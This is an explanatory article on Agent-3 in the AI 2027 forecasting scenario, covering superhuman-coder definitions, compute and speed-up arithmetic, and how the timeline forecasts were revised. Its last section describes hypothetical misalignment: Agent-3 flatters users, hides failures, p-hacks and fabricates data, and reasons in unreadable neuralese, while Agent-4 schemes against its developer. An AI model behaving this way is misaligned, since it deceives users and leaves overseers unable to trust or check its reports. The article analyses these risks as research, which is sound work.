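# Agent-3 in AI 2027: the superhuman coder and the cheap remote worker

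## What is Agent-3, and how does it speed up AI research?

Agent-3 is a fictional AI system in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the world in AI and uses each model it builds to help build the next one. In March 2027, OpenBrain creates Agent-3, the first AI that does the coding in AI research better and faster than any human engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, and the company's algorithms then improve about four times as fast as they would without AI. By September, a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person.

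Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, worked out how much computing power the story needs, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they wanted to fill a gap, because many people argued that AI might take over but hardly anyone had worked through a detailed story of how it could happen. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for such AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of existing, were somewhat later.

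| Date in the story | System or milestone | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems, needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at building experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
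| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human at all of AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy beats any human at AI research | 50 |

The last column gives the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in four weeks without it. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power ("compute") into capable models, and excludes gains from buying more chips. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace. Because the multiplier is a relative speed, a company with a multiplier of 100 would also reach the limits of its methods 100 times sooner, so its total progress would not necessarily be 100 times as large.

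Most of the numbers are in two supplements. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the speed-ups, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the chips. Lifland told AXRP that the compute figures came early and went straight into the story. The takeoff forecast came later and influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it mainly explained the reasoning behind the story, because moving the dates would have meant rewriting much of the text.

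### Coding and choosing

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means thinking up experiments, deciding which to run and interpreting the results. Implementation means writing the code, running it and monitoring it. Skill at selection is called research taste, and Agent-3 is not superhuman at it. Research taste is harder to train than coding. There is plenty of code to train on, and a computer can often check whether code works, but it takes much longer to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

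A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that is superhuman at implementation. A company has one when 5% of its compute could run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder, and the agents must be varied enough to have the same advantage over other top coders with different specialities. Speed is measured by how quickly tasks are finished, so an agent that wastes less effort need not "think" 30 times faster. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements for speed and numbers in all of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run.

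Even with Agent-3, OpenBrain still needs its scientists in March 2027. They decide what to try, and large teams of agents carry it out.

### From chips to coders

The figure of 200,000 copies depends on the model's size, which Dean assumes is about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training. He multiplies an estimated 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o by the square root of a thousandfold increase in training compute, which gives a little over 6 trillion rather than 10 trillion. At half a byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model fills 5 terabytes of memory.

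The calculation uses a hypothetical chip that OpenBrain designs for itself in 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read it at 720 terabytes a second. After the model and some overhead, 11 terabytes remain for the copies' working memory. Each copy is one stream of work, and many copies share one stored model. A copy needs about 25 gigabytes to keep track of 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the chip holds 440 copies. To generate the next token for every copy, the chip has to read the model and all the working memory, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand such chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

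OpenBrain could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. If ten chips share one stored model and serve only ten copies, each step requires reading just 5.3 terabytes, and the ten chips together manage 1,350 steps a second. The thousand chips would then run only 1,000 copies, and total output would drop from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because each group of ten chips would reread the whole model at every step to serve only ten copies.

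In early 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute, the equivalent of about 4,000 of these chips, to run its AI researchers. Dean's table lists 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, about 20 times human thinking speed. The scenario has 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland equate with about 400 tokens a second. The same 4,000 chips could run either, provided that delays between chips stay small, as Dean expects. Dean's formula gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second with the chips in groups of four, and 200,000 copies at about 410 with the chips in groups of ten.

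According to the scenario, the 200,000 copies amount to "50,000 copies of the best human coder", each sped up 30 times, which is four copies per coder. Several copies work together as one engineer, for example by making parallel attempts and keeping the best, or by splitting a job into subtasks. However, a footnote in the July 2025 PDF edition of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* puts the number at roughly eight, as does the Alignment Forum posting. Eight copies per coder would make 25,000 coders, or else require 400,000 copies. The takeoff forecast again pairs 200,000 copies with 50,000 agents, so the authors probably worked with four. The difference matters little, because even with 25,000 such coders, writing code would no longer be the slow part of research.

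Real agent teams in late 2026 are much smaller. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, one two-hundredth of Agent-3's workforce, reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had produced the first such proof in September, taking 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The newer model needed 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the 30 hours refer to the 1,000-agent run, more than ten times as many agents, with a newer model, finished about nine times faster. Adding copies also creates organisational problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when one uses another like a tool but struggle when they must deal with each other as peers.

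### Why coding a hundred times faster gives only a factor of 4 or 5

Each agent codes as well as the best human coder and 30 times faster, and there are many more agents than human coders. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guess that Agent-3 makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. The rest of the research cycle hardly changes, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and agree on what to do next.

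Suppose a research cycle lasts ten days, five of them spent coding. Coding 100 times faster shrinks those five days to little more than an hour, and the cycle still lasts just over five days. Research has sped up by a factor of 2, and even infinitely fast coding could not improve on that. In general, if coding fills a fraction *f* of the cycle, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100).

For this to equal 5, *f* must be about 0.81. If faster coding were the only gain, OpenBrain's researchers must have spent about 81% of the cycle writing code before Agent-3 arrived. For a factor of 4, the share is 76%. Either figure seems high for a company whose experiments can run for days.

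The takeoff forecast derives its multiplier differently. It treats compute as the scarce resource and examines how a nearly unlimited supply of coding could get more research out of each chip.

| Source of gain | How it works | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The company can put all its chips behind the most promising project for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams redesign their work to need less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
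| Less waste | Agents find bugs before a run starts and stop it once the answer is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | Each run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | Identical copies share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritization is the largest and least obvious gain. Today, if a company raised its best team's share of the chips from 20% to 100%, the authors guess that the team would go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle or do something unimportant while the team wrote its next experiment. When the code for the next experiment is ready almost at once, the chips stay busy, and the team could go about five times faster.

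Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the five factors to get a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settle on 5, and the scenario uses 4 for March 2027. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range, and 18 if every factor were at the top.

None of these factors was measured, and there is some reason to think that the method overestimates the speed-up. When the authors extended the same kind of list to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too large. They also cite a survey from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. When asked directly about the overall pace of progress, they gave answers averaging about 5 times the current pace, but their estimates for the separate gains, multiplied together, averaged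 14. People seem to overestimate a speed-up when they break it into parts, perhaps because the parts overlap. For example, a chip-hour saved by stopping an experiment early can't be saved again by making the experiment smaller. If the superhuman coder estimate were inflated to the same degree, Agent-3's multiplier would be nearer 2 than 5. But the list also leaves out some things that would help, such as Agent-3's own modest research taste and the training environments it could build.

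### From 4x to 10x, and on to the superhuman researcher

Once coding is automated, OpenBrain has Agent-3 build training environments for its own weak skills, which are research taste and large-scale coordination. In one of them, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem, and they score higher for more impressive results.

By June 2027 in AI 2027, the multiplier is 10, and algorithms advance by about a year's worth every month. AI progress overall is only about five times faster than normal, because the supply of chips still grows at its normal rate. OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute and devotes 25% to the experiments they design and launch. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, but the best researchers still help with taste and planning, and removing all the humans would slow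 research by half.

The SAR arrives in August, five months after the SC. To see whether so short a gap is reasonable, Kokotajlo and Lifland first ask how long human researchers would need to cross it unaided and with no increase in compute. They consider four cases:

- The first SC already is an SAR, or very nearly. They give this a 15% chance, and the time needed is then zero.
- The missing skills need new training environments that cost no more compute than the old ones (25%). Humans would need about 2 years.
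- The new environments cost much more compute, so that algorithms must first become more efficient (30%). Humans would need about 5 years.
- The gap calls for a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data (30%). Again they put it at about 5 years.

Together, these estimates give a 15% chance of no delay between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, the median gap is 4 years of human-only work, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. Automation speeds up this work by a multiplier that rises from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman AI researcher. The multiplier averages about 10 over that period, so four years of human-only work take about five months. Including the chance of no delay, the median gap is 0.3 years, and in one in ten simulations it is at least 0.95 years. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated a longer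 median of 0.55 years, with a range extending to 2.1 years.

The figure of 25 for the SAR replaces the rejected 417 and comes mostly from small surveys. The authors value research taste so highly because of one of these surveys, in which they asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with research taste alone accounting for a factor of 3.25. This is a very small sample, and the later part of the story depends heavily on it.

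### The compute objection

The most common objection to this is that compute, not labour, sets the pace of AI research. *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts essay about the scenario, points out that engineers do much besides writing code and that progress depends on talent, chips and data together. Making the talent five times more productive would then speed up progress much less than fivefold. A fivefold speedup would require automating far more than 80% of the work, or some other advantage such as better research taste.

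Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments need compute, and say their estimates already allow for it. But they reject the rule that a task taking 10% of researchers' time limits the speed-up to a factor of 10. Their counterexample is an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but poor at coding them. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment it picks, research goes twice as fast even though no single step has become faster. They add that models have kept improving with the amount of compute held fixed, and that AI companies pay their best researchers very large sums, which would be odd if only compute mattered.

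The counterexample is sound, but it depends on research taste, which Agent-3 lacks in March 2027, so it supports the multiplier of 25 better than the multiplier of 4 or 5. For the superhuman coder, the answer to the objection has to be the list of ways to get more out of each chip, and that list is based on guesswork. The evidence on how much compute matters is also thin. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their compute. AI 2027 lowers this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose experiments are larger. This evidence makes a speed-up from abundant coders plausible, but it fits a factor of 2 about as well as a factor of 5.

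Outside forecasters were more cautious. Shortly after the release of GPT-5, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, for the chance that AI progress would triple its pace before 2029. The median expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. When asked to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the forecasting experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

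The survey's threefold rise counts all progress, including progress from more chips. The Agent-3 of March 2027, which roughly doubles the overall pace, would fall short of that threshold, but the Agent-3 of June would meet it. The condition about month-long projects describes an AI with more research ability than a pure coder, yet both groups put the chance of a tripling at only about one in five. The deadline may explain part of that caution. The question required two whole years before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, so an acceleration that began in 2028 would almost certainly have come too late to count. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

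## When did the authors expect a superhuman coder, and how has the forecast held up?

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's schedule, with a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, the medians in the supporting forecast ranged from 2028 to 2033. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) arrived at those dates by forecasting in two ways, extending a trend and adding up the remaining obstacles, and then adjusting the results by judgement for factors such as geopolitics and the economy.

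### Extending the time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

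Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. They thought 6 months would be enough on real work, measured against top experts. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are new to them, so Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need 10 years on METR's scale, with a range from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic estimated only 1.5 months.

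Ten work-years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, so Lifland's central values call for about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that takes about six years, until spring 2031. Lifland gave this steady exponential growth a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, *n* doublings take

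4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

For 16 doublings this comes to about 37 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in spring 2028. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about 4 months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough to count as an SC, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than the ones METR can test. They also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. With these adjustments, Lifland's simulations had a median of August 2027, earlier than either of the central calculations above.

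### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score, such as making code run faster. The median human scores 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6, counting the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic call the benchmark saturated at 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches that level in 2026.

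An AI that saturates RE-Bench is well short of a superhuman coder. RE-Bench tasks take hours instead of months, involve little code, and come with a score that the agent can check at any time. The forecasters list seven gaps of this kind, including one for anything they have overlooked, and estimate how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Their median estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation shortens these totals as AI begins to speed up progress.

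The forecasters disagree most about feedback, the step from projects with clear instructions and automatic tests to projects with only a vague description. Jurkovic allows 3 months for it, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. FutureSearch pointed out that agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 for human experts, and that much of the agents' success came from small adjustments to the starting settings. Lifland expected an AI that could finish month-long projects to have learnt to cope with vagueness along the way. But he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him while affecting real work less than he expected.

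They also differ over codebases of more than 500,000 lines. Lifland and Jurkovic allow 3 months for this gap, while FutureSearch allows 11, partly because suitable training data might be very hard to generate.

The table gives the median year for an SC, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
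| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The May figures come from a revision by Lifland. The most important change was better modeling of diminishing returns to research effort, which alone added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the benchmarks-and-gaps median. Every range in the table is wide enough to include a superhuman coder arriving in either 2027 or 2033.

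### The superexponential curve

In mid-2025 a computational physicist worked through the model's code and published a long critique, mainly of the superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting point, so the AI's present ability hardly affects the forecast. Starting the central calculation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings but only about eight months. When a Reddit user made this change in the simulation, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The critic also objected that the authors gave no range for the 10% figure, though few numbers in the model affect the result more.

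AI 2027's public graph also made the forecast look more aggressive than the central case of the model behind it. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, and a commenter replied that the graph's superexponential line stood at 4 hours by the end of 2025. The model's central values give only about 75 minutes for that date, so the graph made the forecast's error look larger when GPT-5 came out.

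Lifland accepted some of the criticism and agreed to withdraw an argument about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, which if anything pointed to slower growth. His revised model varies the 10% figure and makes superexponential growth more likely as horizons get longer. He replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who starts from a far shorter horizon should also think it less likely that growth is already superexponential.

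The authors kept the general shape of the curve. They argue that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, so the trend must shoot upwards at some point. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend, but not to expect it by a particular date or to choose 10% over, say, 3%. The assumed starting speed has held up better. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon doubled about every 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025.

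In December 2025 the authors disclosed a separate mistake in how the code handled AI's help with research. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. The authors had meant the extra speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gave 3.06. This overstated AI's early effect on progress and made the model's median date about nine months too early.

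### Later, then sooner

That same month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single model and changed the milestone to the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike an SC, an AC need not be 30 times faster than the best engineer.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before full coding automation, and less came from new evidence. Lifland's median for the AC was 2032, with a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of 2085 or later. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The AC is an easier milestone than an AI like Agent-3, so the forecast for such an AI had slipped even further than these dates suggest.

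After the previous revision had moved the forecasts later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (AC) became mid-2028, and Lifland's became mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an AC would need from 3 years to 1 year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This requirement depends heavily on judgement, since no measurement can establish which horizon corresponds to an AC.

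For this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and 20 at the AC, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028.

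The starting value for uplift is uncertain. An earlier METR study had found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, the AC arrives in 13 months with a present uplift of 4 and in 44 months with one of 1.04.

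A newer trial gives some idea of how fast uplift is growing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster using either Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot on a single task and did not compare either group with people working without AI.

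In August, forecasts from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is weak evidence, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three forecasts, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### How closely reality has followed the story

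The authors also compare the scenario's predictions with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track. By August the estimate had risen to 70 to 90%. At 75%, the 23 months between publication and Agent-3 would become about 31, and the superhuman coder would arrive around November 2027. At that pace, the authors expect AC, the easier milestone, in mid-2027.

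This is a good record for such a specific story, with some misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which has not happened. The authors also doubt that the leading companies are as secure as OpenBrain is in the scenario.

But the record covers the easiest part of the story to predict. Up to 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, revenue and benchmark scores, and someone who expected a compute shortage to prevent any takeoff could have extended the same trends. The disagreement is over 2027, when AI is supposed to speed up the research that improves AI. The most direct measure of this, how much AI speeds up research, had the worst pace of the capability measures in August, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

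### The November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided stronger evidence about this feedback in November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

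Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up a less than 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher can also do all the coding, so the forecast for full coding automation is back to 2027, the same year as in the scenario.

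The authors estimated the date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste linearly gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

Most of these results depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 instead of 1.9, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.3. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

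The five-month lead is also debatable. AI 2027 attributes half of progress to algorithms, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain already has a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, which would make the lead two months at most.

### How far away a superhuman coder is

OpenAI has published more about its own research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

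| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those writing the code that runs finished models for users. A superhuman coder would have to do that kind of engineering better than OpenAI's best engineer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are far too optimistic. He estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which implies that its agents would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

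The distance to an SC depends heavily on which of these numbers we use. Starting from 26.7 hours, the horizon must double about three times to meet Jurkovic's requirement, which would take a little over a year at 4.5 months per doubling. It must double between nine and ten times to meet Lifland's, which would take three and a half years. Starting from 12 minutes on OpenAI's real work, it must double about twelve times to reach the 6 months that they thought an SC would need on real work, which would take four and a half years.

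The 12-minute figure probably understates the agents' ability. Researchers sometimes give unclear or impossible instructions, and an agent that fails for that reason lowers the success rate even on short tasks. Naam also writes that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, but the success rates in the table suggest faster progress. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If success falls with task length along the S-shaped curve that METR normally uses, the horizon doubled roughly twice in seven months, about as fast as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work in October.

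METR's newest results point to the same weakness that worried FutureSearch. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

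METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. A superhuman coder would not need to do that, since people could still choose the experiments. It would still have to turn their vague descriptions into working code without a test to check against. FutureSearch's estimate of the time needed to close that gap was three times Lifland's.

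## In what sense is Agent-3 misaligned?

Agent-3 has the skill to work well even where no test can check the result, as a superhuman coder must, but it is reliably honest only about things that someone can check. OpenBrain trains its models to be helpful, harmless and honest by teaching them the Spec, a written statement of the goals, rules and principles they are meant to follow. According to a footnote in AI 2027, a model has internalised the Spec correctly if it pursues all and only the goals written there and obeys the rules in all circumstances. A model that follows the Spec only as a means to something else is misaligned, however well it behaves.

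The authors grade OpenBrain's models by this standard:

- Agent-2 is mostly aligned. It flatters people a little and sticks to the company line where there is one.
- Agent-3 is "misaligned but not adversarially so". It does not scheme against OpenBrain, but it tries to do what looks good to the company instead of what is actually good.
- Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. Its copies collectively understand that they want something different from what OpenBrain wants, and they deliberately work against the company to get it.

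### Neuralese and self-training

Two algorithmic advances turn Agent-2 into Agent-3. Both make the model more capable, and both make its honesty harder to judge.

The first is neuralese. A language model produces each token by passing information up through a stack of layers. The later layers can send their results back to the early layers only through the token the model writes, so any chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must pass through text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the numbers the model computes with. The vector inside the model contains several thousand such numbers. Neuralese feeds this vector straight back to the early layers, so it could carry over 1,000 times more information than a token. Agent-3 also stores its memories as vectors, in memory banks that many copies can share.

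With earlier models, researchers could get a good idea of what a model was doing from its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Agent-3 reasons in vectors that people can't read, so researchers have to ask it to summarise its own thoughts or try to decode the vectors with tools that are not yet good enough. AI 2027 says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in faithful English.

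AI 2027 also explains why, as far as its authors knew, no leading company had adopted neuralese by April 2025. When an ordinary model trains on a finished sentence, it can predict every word at once because it already has all the earlier words. With neuralese, it has to compute the vectors one after another, which wastes much of the chips' capacity. AI 2027 predicts that better techniques will make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

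The second advance is iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain uses far more compute than usual on a problem, for example by letting Agent-3 think for longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. In the distillation step, it trains the model to reach the same results quickly and with less compute. It then repeats both steps with the improved model. The Go program AlphaGo learned this way, and the method has long worked for mathematics and code, where a rule or test can identify the best attempts.

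By 2027 in the story, models can judge quality well enough that OpenBrain can use the method on more subjective work too. This matters for honesty because only another model judges such work. An attempt that fools the judge counts as one of the best, and the next round trains Agent-3 to produce more like it.

### How training bends the word "honest"

AI 2027 gives a detailed guess at how Agent-3's character forms, but stresses that researchers have reached no consensus. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate any kind of author by predicting internet text. At this point it is harmless and has no fixed character. OpenBrain then trains it to always play a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. This works, and the model also learns what it is and what situation it is in.

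Agent-3's misalignment starts with agency training, in which OpenBrain rewards the model for completing long and difficult tasks. Strict honesty sometimes lowers the model's score, so training gradually narrows what it counts as dishonest. It stops treating convenient phrasing, or claims it isn't sure about, as lies. Training also shifts the balance between its principles, until it considers lying acceptable when a task requires it.

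Some useful habits also turn into goals. At first the model gathers resources or flatters people to be a better assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose every time uses compute and occasionally interferes with its work, so training gradually removes this reasoning. The model then pursues resources and approval for their own sake.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) assumes that OpenBrain devotes about 95% of its research effort and experiments to capabilities. In its example of how this can distort a well-meant rule, the Spec requires Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 concludes that humanity would be better off if AI developed more slowly. If it stops work to complain, the staff will probably treat this as a bug and keep training. Even thinking about the question takes time away from the task. Training therefore favours a model that believes whatever lets it keep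 working. Such a model still follows the Spec in some sense, and it never has to decide to deceive anyone.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a model can learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Kokotajlo describes a small neural network that researchers trained to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it toward the corner. This shows that when several goals earn the same reward, training does not determine which one a model learns. It is much weaker evidence that training would corrupt a concept like honesty after the model had learned it correctly.

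### Why the tests are inconclusive

Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter its users and covers up its failures. It uses the same statistical tricks as some human scientists, such as p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the ones that look impressive). Before its honesty training, it sometimes makes up data entirely. OpenBrain sees fewer of these incidents as the training continues.

A drop in detected lies could mean that Agent-3 lies less or that its overseers catch a smaller share of its lies. Suppose Agent-3 lies in 10% of its reports and its overseers catch half of the lies, so they find lies in 5% of reports. Some months later they find lies in only 1%. Agent-3 may now lie in 2% of its reports, with half of the lies still caught, or it may still lie in 10%, with only one lie in ten caught. The overseers see only the product of the lying rate and the detection rate, and training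 that punishes the lies they catch can lower either one.

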